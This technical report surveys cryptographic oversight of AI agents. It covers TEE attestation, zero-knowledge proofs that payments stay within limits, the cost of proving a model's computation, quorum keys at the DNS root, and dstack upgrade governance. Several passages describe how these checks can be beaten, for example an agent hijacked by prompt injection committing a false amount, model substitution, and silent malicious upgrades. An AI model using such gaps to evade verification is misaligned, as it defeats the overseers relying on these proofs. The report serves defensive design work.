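Using more hosts therefore makes sense for checking an agent's work, but not for protecting its data, unless the operator splits the data so that no host has all of it. Splitting the data slows the system and increases network traffic.

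### What a machine's identifier reveals

A stable identifier lets verifiers recognise a machine they have seen before. Two customers who compare identifiers could discover that agents with different names share a server, which may suggest that the agents have the same operator. A customer could also notice when an operator changes machines. An earlier version of the alliance's server returned a shortened hash of the identifier, but the same machine always got the same hash, so verifiers could still recognise it.

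Google can also see from its lookup which machine someone is checking and when. DCEA can reveal more to the verifier, because a virtual TPM's certificates often include the cloud region. According to Flashbots, the certificates on Google Cloud also identify the customer's project.

Rezabek and colleagues suggest comparing the evidence inside the agent's virtual machine and releasing only a yes or no. This keeps the certificates private, but the verifier has to trust the TEE's report that the check succeeded, and someone who could forge that report could also forge the "yes".

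Their other proposal avoids this problem. The operator would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the two pieces of evidence match and that the TPM's certificate comes from one of a set of approved cloud companies, without revealing which one. A forger would still need a valid TPM signature. Cloud companies would first have to publish the lists that such proofs require, and Rezabek and colleagues expect that persuading them to do so will be the main challenge.

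## Zero-knowledge proofs about an agent's conduct

Remote attestation depends on the security of the chip and the building that houses it, but a zero-knowledge proof depends on neither. Anyone can check one with ordinary software, and physical access to a server doesn't help an attacker forge one. The mathematics is reliable, but it is harder to make sure that a proof concerns what the agent really did.

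### The parts of a proof

Every proof has a public statement, which the verifier sees, and a private witness, the data that make the statement true. If an agent claims that a payment is within its limit, the statement refers to commitments to the payment and the limit, and the witness contains the amounts themselves. The prover is the agent's software. The verifier might be an insurer or another company's agent.

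*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the three standard requirements for a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. Zero knowledge means the verifier could have simulated everything it sees without the witness, so it learns nothing except that the statement is true.

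Some products called "zero-knowledge" do not guarantee that private data stays hidden. Allen and colleagues note that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use the term for proofs that are merely short, and a short proof can still leak data.

### Proving that a payment is within a secret limit

Suppose a company lets its agent spend up to *L* = $500 per payment, and the agent wants to pay *x* = $320. The company's insurer wants evidence that the payment is within the limit, but the company doesn't want to reveal either number. Pedersen commitments, which Gopalakrishna's system also uses, make such a proof possible. They rely on two public points on an elliptic curve, *G* and *H*, which anyone can add and multiply by whole numbers.

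1. The company commits to the limit with a random number *r*: *C*₁ = *L*·*G* + *r*·*H*. It signs *C*₁, because an agent that chose its own limit could choose a trillion dollars.
2. The agent commits to the payment with another random number *s*: *C*₂ = *x*·*G* + *s*·*H*.
3. The insurer subtracts one from the other: *C*₁ − *C*₂ = (*L* − *x*)·*G* + (*r* − *s*)·*H*. The result is a commitment to the difference, *d* = *L* − *x*, although the insurer knows neither amount.
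4. The agent proves that *x* and *d* both lie between 0 and 2^32 − 1.

Here *d* is 180. In the simplest kind of range proof, the agent writes 180 as a 32-digit binary number (128 + 32 + 16 + 4) and commits to each digit. It proves that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1, without revealing which. The insurer then checks that the digit commitments, weighted by powers of two, add up to the commitment to *d*.

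The range matters because this arithmetic wraps around at a number *q*, as a clock does at twelve. If the agent tried to pay $620, *d* would be −120, which wraps around to *q* − 120. That number has more than 70 decimal digits, so it can't fit into 32 binary digits.

Because commitments can be added, the insurer could also check the day's total payments against a daily limit. The range proof for *x* stops the agent from entering a negative payment to offset a large one. But the insurer needs a commitment for every payment. As with a TRACE transcript, the total omits any payment the agent never reports.

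In Gopalakrishna's version, the cap is public and only the amount is hidden. A trading agent proves that a client's order of $7.35 million is below a cap of $10 million. The system uses Bulletproofs, a compact range proof. One 32-bit proof is 608 bytes, and one virtual processor core created it in 6.2 milliseconds and verified it in 1.0. A limit check needs two ranges, so its proof would take closer to 12 milliseconds to create, judging by the paper's timings for larger proofs.

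### Tying the proof to the transaction

So far the agent has proved something about only two hidden numbers, so it could still reuse the proof tomorrow, or commit to $320 and tell the bank to pay $620. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) defines what the public statement should include to prevent this.

| What the statement includes | What could happen without it |
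|---|---|
| An identifier derived from the agent's secret key | Another agent presents the proof as its own |
| A hash of the exact request | A proof for a permitted request authorises a different one |
| A hash of the context, such as the type of environment | A proof made in a test system works in the live one |
| The policy's identifier and version | An agent keeps using an older, looser policy |
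| A nonce and a time | Somebody replays an old proof |

The software also has to write each request in one standard form before hashing it, or the same request could produce different hashes. The verifier has to keep a record of the nonces it has already accepted. The pair's own prototype leaves out the context hash.

Even a proof with everything in the table covers only the action that the agent asked permission for, which may differ from the action it then takes. In the payment example, the bank has to know the amount anyway, so the agent could reveal *x* and *s* to the bank, which would recompute *C*₂ and reject a payment that didn't match. The insurer would still depend on the bank to do this. The bank would also have to refuse payments that arrive without a proof, since otherwise a compromised agent could leave it out.

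### Four kinds of statement

Researchers have tried to prove different things about agents. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Binding Agent ID* that a registered program ran, and Gopalakrishna proves facts about hidden numbers. Zhou (2026) proves in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that two texts match. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) collect evidence in *VET Your Agent* that an outside server sent the replies an agent acted on.

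| Design | What valid evidence shows | What the verifier still takes on trust | Time to create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A registered program processed these inputs in this order | The remote model and any input with no verified source | 15–40 seconds per step |
| Gopalakrishna | A hidden number satisfies an approved rule | That the number is the real one | 6.2 milliseconds for one range |
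| Zhou | Two hidden texts are similar enough | Where the texts came from | 174–750 milliseconds |
| Grigor and colleagues | A named server gave this reply to this request | The server, and a notary or a TEE | 5.8 seconds for a whole trading decision |

Binding Agent ID uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and proves that this program turned the input into the output. The agent's identifier includes a hash of the program, so someone who steals its signing key can't substitute different code. Each proof also verifies the previous one, which prevents the operator from dropping or reordering earlier steps, although the operator could still withhold the most recent steps.

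A test session with two login steps and three turns of conversation took about 163 seconds to prove on an Apple M1 computer. The programs themselves ran for less than 20 milliseconds per step, and verification took at most 93 milliseconds. The proof grew by about 250 kilobytes per step and reached 1.2 megabytes, although the paper's appendix describes its size as constant.

Binding Agent ID proves the execution of a program that calls a language model over the internet and checks evidence that the reply came from the provider's server. The proof does not cover the model's own computation. Zhou describes it as a proof of the model's entire computation and advertises a speed-up of about 690 times over it, but the two systems prove different things. Zhou's better objection is that the program's hash stays the same when an agent acquires new tools while running.

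### When a valid proof rests on false input

If Gopalakrishna's trading agent has an order for $12.5 million, it cannot prove that the order is under the $10 million cap. But an agent that an attacker has taken over through prompt injection could commit to $7.35 million instead and produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna calls this the "source-integrity gap". The proof shows that the committed number satisfies the rule, but nothing ties that number to the company's order records.

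Binding Agent ID has a similar gap in its login step. Its proof shows that a new scan of the owner's face resembles a stored template, each represented as a list of 128 numbers. The prover supplies both lists, and nothing in the published protocol shows that a camera produced the new one. Someone who copied the template could apparently submit it as both lists and get a perfect match.

One remedy is to run the proving software next to the order database, so that the agent never handles the amount, and have the database sign the commitment. Gopalakrishna prefers this arrangement, but it works only if the database's operator cooperates.

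The other remedy is to run the proving software in a TEE that reads the order itself. Gopalakrishna links the TEE's attestation and the proof to each other. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and the order reference, and the proof depends on a hash of the attestation, so an attacker can't combine a genuine attestation with somebody else's proof. So far Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a mock attestation authority whose key anyone can derive, which shows that the software works but not that the arrangement is secure.

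The TEE also needs its own encrypted connection to the database, because an untrusted machine relays its traffic and could otherwise send it false orders. The measured software must include the database's trust anchor. Using a TEE means trusting the hardware and its manufacturer, which the proof alone did not require. And if an employee typed in the wrong amount, every check would still pass. Allen and colleagues similarly note that software fetching web data for a trusted computer can establish which website the data came from, but not that the website is right.

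### Matching outputs

Zhou's proof is meant to help detect an operator that has swapped its model. Someone reruns the declared model on the recorded input. The agent then proves that the new text has the same characters as the original in a large enough share of positions, without revealing either text. Proving this took 174 milliseconds for texts of 1,024 characters and 750 milliseconds for 4,096. Verification took 1.3 milliseconds in both cases.

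Zhou acknowledges that the proof doesn't show that the declared model produced the second text. An operator could supply the same text twice, so the verifier has to trust whoever reran the model.

The method also depends on models giving the same answer when they get the same prompt again, and many don't. Zhou sent the same prompts ten times to each of nine models, with random sampling turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched each other in 98.7% of positions on average, and Kimi K2.5's in 16.9%. Zhou suggests a pass mark of 10% for prose, but answers from different models matched in 11.4% of positions on average, so a substitute model might often pass.

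### A trading agent with notarised web sessions

Most agents use models that run on another company's servers. VET therefore treats the model provider as trusted and protects against the agent's host, which could invent or alter the provider's replies. It does this with notarised web sessions:

1. The host's software opens an encrypted connection to the provider together with a notary. Neither can complete the session alone.
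2. The host sends the request and reads the reply. The notary takes part in the encryption but never sees the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. The host shows the verifier selected parts of the transcript and keeps the rest hidden, including its access key.

An operator who colluded with the notary or stole its signing key could forge a session. An alternative is a TEE proxy, which forwards the traffic from inside protected hardware and attests to what passed through. But the proxy handles the text unencrypted, so any leak from the hardware would expose the text.

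Grigor and colleagues tried both methods with a trading agent called VeriTrade. The agent fetched prices and prediction-market data through a TEE proxy, because this information is public, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade. Over 20 runs of each method, a decision took an average of 5.8 seconds when a notary covered the model call and 4.2 seconds when the proxy did. The team chose the notary for model calls because they contain access keys and may contain secret prompts, and because the extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters to an agent that trades periodically.

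Calls through a notary get slower as a conversation grows. In separate tests with five models, a TEE proxy added at most about 20% to the time of a direct call. A notary added 16% to 77% for the first message, but by the 32nd message calls took two to eight times as long as direct ones. The agent resends the whole conversation with each message, so the notary has more data to process each time. Summarising older messages would reduce the delay.

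VET doesn't guarantee that a session is recent. A host could present last week's decision as today's, or run the agent ten times and show only the answer it likes. A nonce from the verifier would help against old sessions, but the verifier would need a complete record of the agent's runs to detect discarded answers.

### What it costs to prove a whole model's work

Proving a language model's entire computation used to be impractical, and some recent papers still describe it that way. Grigor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technique worked only for models up to about the size of GPT-2. In August 2026, Gopalakrishna excluded it because each proof for a 13-billion-parameter model had taken about 15 minutes in 2024.

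Those figures are now out of date. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every step of a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia graphics processor (an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell). This costs about 6.4 cents, and proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 33.6 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,024 tokens, which is 341 times as long as running the model. Proofs remain very slow without a graphics processor. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large took almost nine minutes for 16 tokens on 32 processor threads.

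Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Each proof in the main test was about 135 megabytes and took 19 seconds to check.

Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. Solberg reports that it handles 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. That is about nine seconds per 1,024-token passage, averaged over batches of 24. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows the passage, whereas Sable's covers the whole reply.

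Both systems prove the computation of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary model arithmetic varies with the hardware and the workload. Sable's modified model agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time on a standard text. The proof applies to the answers customers receive only if the provider serves them the modified model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks random samples of the work the normal model actually did. This allows for small rounding differences, but at the default settings a provider could also skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

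Proving the model's work is mostly unnecessary for a payment limit. Sable's 92.5-second proof takes about 8,000 times as long as the two-range limit check, which also runs on far cheaper hardware. For an agent that made 50 model calls of 4,096 tokens each, proving them all would take about 77 minutes and cost $3.20. The insurer would then know which model had proposed the payments, but not whether they were within the limit. The limit check establishes this regardless of which model the agent used. Full proofs make more sense when the promise is about which model is used, for instance when a lender has told a regulator that one audited model makes all its credit decisions.

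### Who can replace a faulty rule or key

Some proof systems start from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps a copy can later forge proofs of false statements. Groth16, which Zhou and the authorisation prototype use, is one of them. Developers can create the numbers jointly with many people, so that forgery is impossible as long as one participant destroys their share. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which tried sampled proofs on a 70-billion-parameter model, used test parameters generated on the researchers' own machines. Those parameters are fine for measuring speed, but a customer shouldn't rely on them. Bulletproofs need no such secret, but somebody has to choose *G* and *H* openly, because anyone who knew how to write *H* as a multiple of *G* could change a committed amount afterwards.

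In Gopalakrishna's system, a governance team approves every rule by signing it, and the software that verifies proofs checks that signature each time it reads a rule. A compromised agent therefore can't register a cap of $20 million for itself. To correct a faulty rule, the team signs a new version, and proofs made under the old version stop working. The team also uses its signing key to approve the software that may create proofs. Anyone who controls that key could raise the cap until every order passed, and Gopalakrishna assumes that nobody steals it. Requiring a quorum of signers would reduce this risk.

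The other designs give this power to different people. With Binding Agent ID, the agent's owner can update its blockchain record or deregister the agent. The contract logs each update with a version and time, but no outsider has to approve the new program. In VET, the notary's public key is part of a document whose hash serves as the agent's identifier. Nobody can change the notary without being noticed, because a new key produces a new identifier. But if someone steals the old key, any verifier that still accepts the old identifier will keep accepting forged sessions.

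Finally, the verifier needs the right verification key, which corresponds to one exact mathematical version of the rule. The supplier of the verification software could replace this key with one for a weaker rule, and the software would still report a valid proof. Verifiers can guard against this if the supplier publishes the rule and a way to reproduce the key.

Mistakes in the mathematical form are especially awkward because the old proofs don't reveal which payments exploited them. Suppose the developers forgot to require that each binary digit be 0 or 1, so that a $620 payment could pass. They could fix the rule in a day, but to find the earlier payments that exploited the flaw, an auditor would have to ask for the amounts and random numbers behind every commitment.

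### Proving that a credential is still valid without naming the agent

Like the status lists for credentials, Zhou's system can undo the privacy its proofs provide. An agent can hide most of its certificate with a proof that takes about 15 milliseconds to create, but the published verification procedure ends by looking up whether that particular certificate has been revoked.

The agent can instead prove that its hidden serial number falls in a gap between revoked ones. If the authority has revoked numbers 104, 233 and 871, an agent with number 512 can prove that its number lies between 233 and 871.

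1. The authority sorts the revoked numbers, puts them in a Merkle tree like those in Certificate Transparency, and signs the root with the current time. It adds a marker at each end of the list, so that every valid number has two neighbours.
2. The agent downloads the whole list and finds its neighbours, 233 and 871.
3. The agent proves in zero knowledge that the issuer signed a credential with a number *n*, that *a* and *b* are next to each other in the tree, and that *a* < *n* < *b*. It keeps all three numbers hidden.
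4. The verifier checks the proof against the issuer's key, the signed root and its own nonce.

An agent with number 233 could not do this, because no two neighbouring entries have 233 between them. The proof must use the same *n* throughout, or a revoked agent could combine its own credential with a gap that contains another agent's number. With a million revoked credentials, the tree has about 20 levels, so the proof must cover roughly 40 hashes. Specialised hash functions such as Poseidon, which the authorisation prototype uses, reduce the computation needed to prove each hash.

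As with a status list, the verifier's information is only as recent as the last signed root it accepts. Whoever signs the root can revoke, and can turn a revocation into a suspension by removing the number from the next list.

A dishonest authority could also use the roots to track agents. If it gave each agent a different list, the root in a proof would reveal which agent had made the proof. Agents and verifiers therefore need to confirm that everyone sees the same root, for example by using witnesses, as transparency logs do.

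The rest of the message must not identify the agent either. The authorisation prototype puts a plain hash of the agent's secret key in every public statement, so verifiers could link all the agent's visits. If a design avoids this and the authority later revokes an agent for fraud, a shop can't tell from old proofs which visitor was the revoked agent.

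## Keys controlled by a group: the DNS root and dstack

Requiring a quorum is one way to protect a powerful key, such as the one that approves every rule in Gopalakrishna's system. Two working examples are the key at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS) and dstack, open-source software that runs applications, including AI agents, in TEEs. Both can require a quorum, but each has some important powers that can be used without one.

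### Four ways to require a quorum

Secret sharing divides a key into shares, which the holders recombine when they need the key. In the standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, the key is the starting value of a curve. Take a 3-of-5 rule and a tiny key, 7. The person who creates the shares picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms

*P*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².

The five holders receive *P*(1) = 12, *P*(2) = 21, *P*(3) = 34, *P*(4) = 51 and *P*(5) = 72. Any three of these points determine the curve. The first three holders, for example, recover the key as

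3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Two holders can't do this because many curves pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

The key is most vulnerable when its parts are recombined, because the computer that recombines them briefly has the whole key. Anyone who copies the key from that computer no longer needs the other holders.

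Threshold signing avoids this because the holders combine results instead of shares. iExec describes the same idea for decryption. If *K* is a point on an elliptic curve, the first three holders compute 12*K*, 21*K* and 34*K*, and anybody can then work out

3 × 12*K* − 3 × 21*K* + 34*K* = 7*K*.

This is what the whole key, 7, would have produced, but nobody has assembled that key, and with realistic numbers nobody can recover it from the result. Signing takes extra steps because many signature methods need a secret random number for each signature. The holders must also generate the key jointly, since anyone who created it alone would have had the whole key.

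Other quorum rules don't split a key. With separate signatures, often called multisig, each signer has a complete key and the verifier counts the valid signatures, so everyone can see who signed. A threshold signature usually looks like an ordinary one, which protects the signers' privacy but makes it harder to establish later who approved a bad decision. With smart cards, several people unlock a device that holds the whole key, so an attacker who can get the key out of the device doesn't need the cards.

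| Arrangement | Where the whole key exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that holders recombine | On the computer that recombines them | Recovering the DNS root key from a backup |
| Threshold signing or decryption | Nowhere | Planned for iExec's key service |
| Separate signatures | Each signer has a different key | Optional approvals in dstack |
| Smart cards | Inside the device they unlock | DNS root ceremonies |

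### The arithmetic of three out of five

Suppose each of five signers has an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that exactly three are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.113%,

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. Adding the cases of four and five gives about 0.12%. If each signer also has an independent 10% chance of being absent when needed, the same method gives a 0.86% chance that at least three are absent and the quorum is missing.

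| Signatures required | Attackers control a quorum | Quorum is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A single keyholder would have a 5% risk of compromise and a 10% risk of absence, so the 3-of-5 rule is much better on both counts.

That advantage can disappear if the signers have something in common. If three of them work for one company, and there is a 5% chance that an intruder in its systems takes all three keys, the rule is no better than a single key. If all five use the same wallet program, and there is a 1% chance a year of a flaw that exposes every key in it, the risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Signers in one country may all have to obey the same court. Several signers can also be absent at the same time, as happened with the DNS root in 2020.

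### The DNS root ceremonies

DNSSEC's chain of signatures starts from one key, the root's. That key authenticates the keys of .com and other top-level domains, which authenticate the keys of names such as example.com. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store the root's key as a trust anchor. The Agent Name Service's Silver check therefore depends on the root's key.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, manages this key through its IANA department. Copies of the whole key sit inside tamper-resistant hardware security modules (HSMs) at guarded sites in California and Virginia. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff use the key at ceremonies, usually four a year, to sign a set of working keys for the next three months. The working keys sign the root's records from day to day, so the main key can stay offline.

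Under the long-standing rules, seven outsiders called Trusted Community Representatives serve as cryptographic officers at each site, and three of them must be present to activate an HSM. Their cards stay in safe-deposit boxes at the site, and each officer keeps the key to a box. The officers can't sign anything by themselves because IANA's staff control the vault and the equipment. The staff normally can't sign without the officers. Another seven representatives hold recovery shares, and five of them would have to combine their shares to unlock a backup if every working HSM failed.

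The two quorums suit their purposes. With the same illustrative odds as before, fewer than three of the seven officers would be available only 0.02% of the time, while fewer than five of the seven share holders would be available 2.6% of the time. Availability matters more for ceremonies because they have deadlines. Recovery should almost never happen, and a higher quorum makes it harder for dishonest holders to unlock a stolen backup. A missed ceremony wouldn't be an immediate disaster, because keys are signed in advance. IANA plans to sign the working keys for the second quarter of 2027 on 10 February, about seven weeks before they come into use.

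In 2020 travel restrictions kept the officers away, and ICANN writes that the pandemic temporarily forced them to attend only remotely. Several officers sent their box keys to IANA's staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched online. This kept the root signed, but it gave the staff everything they needed to use the signing key.

ICANN chooses the representatives from volunteers, excluding its own employees and those of Verisign, the company that holds the working keys. According to IANA's list of ceremonies, ICANN replaced five officers and two share holders between November 2023 and November 2025. The representatives can refuse to take part in a ceremony, but they don't appoint their successors.

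ICANN also decides when to replace the root key, and it consults the public about major changes. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarises a consultation on signing the root with a different algorithm. The consultation drew 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical objections.

### The October 2026 key change

On 11 October 2026 the DNS root switched to a new key, KSK-2024. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected.

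IANA had generated the key in April 2024 and published it in the root's records in January 2025. A resolver that updates automatically must see a new key, signed with the old one, for 30 days before trusting it. The wait gives operators time to notice if a thief has used a stolen old key to introduce a new one. Shortly before the switch, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted KSK-2024. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, expected most people to notice nothing unless AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

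The next step is to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. According to slides from DNS-OARC, an organisation for DNS operators, the root will keep publishing the old key for a while, marked as revoked so that resolvers stop trusting it. IANA plans to delete the private key in April 2027.

According to the same slides, ICANN intends to change the key every three years, but the previous change was in 2018. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic and then to an upgrade to new HSMs, which required a new key. IANA had already generated a key, KSK-2023, but never put it into service.

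Replacing the key slowly would be dangerous if somebody stole it. From February 2025 resolvers trusted a second key, so ICANN could have switched to it early in an emergency. IANA had planned to keep that key on standby for nearly two years. Once IANA revokes the old key in January, there will be no spare until resolvers trust the next one, which IANA plans to generate in April 2027. If somebody stole the key in between, ICANN would have to either keep using it or break every resolver that hadn't yet accepted its replacement.

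### An upgrade under dstack

dstack began at Phala, the TEE hosting company that belongs to the Proof of Cloud Alliance, and is now a project of the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. The project page for dstack lists NEAR AI and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, among its production users.

A TEE usually encrypts stored data with a key tied to one chip, so an agent can't move to another machine and still read its own files. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) replaces the chip's key with a key service that runs in its own TEE. The service derives each application's keys from a single root key and releases them only to approved software. Anyone who can approve software for an agent can therefore access the agent's data.

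The approvals are in a smart contract on a blockchain. For a payments agent whose contract requires several signatures, an upgrade goes like this:

1. The developer prepares the new version and computes a hash of its configuration file, which lists the programs to run and settings such as whether the logs are public.
2. The developer submits the hash to the agent's contract. Signers, who might include developers, a security auditor and users' representatives, review the change and sign.
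3. Once enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to its approved list. If the contract has a timelock, a compulsory delay comes first.
4. The new version starts in a TEE, and the hardware produces an attestation that covers the hash and an identifier for the machine.
5. The key service checks the attestation against Intel's keys, then looks up the hash and the machine in the contract.
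6. If both are on the list, the key service sends the agent its keys over an encrypted connection. The new version can now read the old version's data.

A new program can run under an approved hash if the configuration file identifies it by a label such as "latest", which the project page uses in its own example. The label can later point to a different program while the text of the file, and so its hash, stays the same. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* claims that nobody can make such a substitution, but its reason, that changing a program's label changes the hash, only covers changes to the label itself. To prevent the substitution, developers need to identify each program by its own hash, and signers should refuse any file that doesn't identify every program this way.

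### Who can act alone

Phala explains that an agent's contract initially belongs to the single account that created it. The operator can use that account to approve a new version immediately, without telling anyone.

*Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust* describes how an operator could abuse this power. The operator launches a harmless open-source application, waits until users trust it with private data, then upgrades it to a version that copies the data out. Recording approvals on a blockchain makes the upgrade visible, but users see only a new hash unless the operator also publishes the code.

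Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* first states that every authorisation change goes through several signers and a delay, but later marks both as optional. For production systems, Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, a quorum of at least two-thirds and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. These recommendations may still let one organisation act alone. If it employs four of six signers and a second organisation employs the other two, the first can meet a 4-of-6 quorum by itself.

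A timelock gives users notice of an upgrade, provided they or someone they trust watches the contract. They can then stop sending data, but they can't veto the upgrade, and the new version will be able to read what they have already sent. Without a timelock, the public record shows the upgrade only after it has happened.

Some deployments do separate these powers. Lit Protocol, which manages cryptographic keys for other applications, requires a multisig approval and a separate deployment for each upgrade, and states that no employee can do both alone. A user would still want to know who employs the signers.

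Phala also has power over agents it doesn't own. On its hosted service, it runs a shared contract that lists the approved operating systems and the machines that run the key service. Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* shows that the owner of such a contract can also approve new software for the key service. An owner who approved a malicious operating system could use it to report an agent's correct hash while copying its data. Phala's assurance that there is "no Phala-operated allowlist in the middle" is misleading because it is true only of the list of agent versions. A customer who wants independence from Phala has to run a separate key service and contract.

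### If the key service fails

Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to run the key service. In the first, every node has a copy of the root key. The service keeps running as long as one node does, but a break-in at any node exposes every application's keys. In the second, each node holds a share of the root key, and an attacker has to compromise a quorum of nodes to get it.

The paper presents both as developed, but Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* calls the root key "a single point of trust" and lists splitting it as a future plan. So even if dstack requires four people to approve an upgrade, a single compromised key-service machine can bypass them. Similarly, one node holds the full key in iExec's first version.

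An outage is less serious than a theft. According to Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery*, an application can request its keys only when the service is running. An agent that already has its keys can presumably keep running, but it can't restart or move to another machine. If every copy of the root key were lost, the encrypted data would be permanently unreadable.

The key service must also read the contract's current state, usually through a server run by another company. That server could falsely report that an unapproved hash is on the list, so Phala recommends comparing responses from several providers.

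If the root key may have leaked, Zhou and colleagues propose replacing it through the contract, with a period in which both keys work so that applications can re-encrypt their data. This doesn't protect data that a thief has already copied and decrypted. In the split version, the nodes can also replace their shares without changing the key, so an attacker can't combine a share stolen before the replacement with one stolen after it.

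### Approving slowly and stopping quickly

Phala's timelock provides a useful delay before upgrades, but it also applies in emergencies, when a delay is harmful. Suppose the signers learn at noon on Monday that an approved version lets attackers redirect payments, and they take four hours to sign its removal. With a 72-hour timelock, the key service keeps releasing keys to that version until 4 p.m. on Thursday. Phala says the delay is intentional, because every change should be open to review.

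Removal also doesn't stop an agent that already has its keys. Someone has to shut it down, and an operator that was part of the fraud wouldn't. Old versions may also stay approved because Phala's instructions for undoing an upgrade of the key service assume that the old version's measurements are still registered. This is convenient after a bad upgrade, but it also lets an operator go back to a version with a known flaw.

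As with the Proof of Cloud Alliance's machine list, a better rule would let a few signers suspend and require more to revoke. Neither dstack nor the DNS root works this way, but a proposal for five signers might be:

- Two of five signers can suspend a version immediately, for at most 72 hours.
- Three of five can approve a new version after a delay, or extend a suspension.
- Four of five can revoke a version permanently, after the operator has had a chance to respond.

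In the earlier example, attackers would have a 2.3% chance of controlling enough signers to suspend an agent, about twenty times their chance of controlling enough to approve malicious software. That risk is reasonable if a wrongful suspension only delays invoices by three days, but an agent running something that people depend on from hour to hour would need a higher quorum or a safe fallback. The same two signers must also be unable to renew the suspension, or they could keep an agent shut down indefinitely.

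For the suspension to work, agents would have to renew their keys regularly, perhaps every hour, and erase the old ones. This would make them depend more on the key service, since an outage of more than an hour would stop every agent.

In other systems, in use or in draft, the group has less control. A browser maker can decide on its own to distrust a certificate authority. The Agent Name Service's registration authority needs a quorum of reports before it can suppress an agent, but it makes the decision itself.

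### Lost keys, conflicts, appeals and court orders

If a DNS root officer loses their credentials, IANA can replace the officer or issue new cards at a ceremony. Four of the seven officers at a site could lose theirs without blocking the next signing. A dstack operator with a single account has no such protection. Only the current owner can approve a version or transfer the contract, so losing that account's key freezes the agent on its last approved version, with any security flaws it has. By default, the contract also restricts which machines may run the agent. If the agent's machine broke down after the key was lost, the operator couldn't approve a replacement, and the agent's data would be lost. Phala recommends regular checks that all signers can still be reached.

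ICANN and Verisign employees cannot serve as representatives, which is an established safeguard against conflicts of interest. The nearest equivalent for dstack is Phala's recommendation of at least two organisations. A stronger safeguard, also proposed for the Proof of Cloud Alliance, would be for signers with a commercial interest to abstain. Each would need a named substitute. Otherwise, if two of six signers abstained under a 4-of-6 rule, the remaining four would all have to agree.

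ICANN's bylaws let people harmed by its decisions ask for reconsideration or an independent review, though this can take far longer than an emergency allows. Phala's governance guide has no appeal procedure, so an operator whose version the signers had removed could only try to persuade them to approve it again. A fair process would at least include a second decision by people who hadn't taken part in the first.

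An American court could order ICANN to stop a ceremony even if the officers live abroad, because ICANN is a California corporation and both ceremony sites are in the United States. A court could also order a hosting company to switch off a dstack agent, and the signers could not prevent it. It would be harder for a court to have the agent altered to spy on its users. If the contract and key service worked as intended, a quorum of signers would have to approve the altered version, and its hash would appear on the blockchain even if the signers were forbidden to explain it. Choosing signers from several countries would make such an order harder to enforce, but it would also make it harder for a court to force them to withdraw approval from a fraudulent agent.
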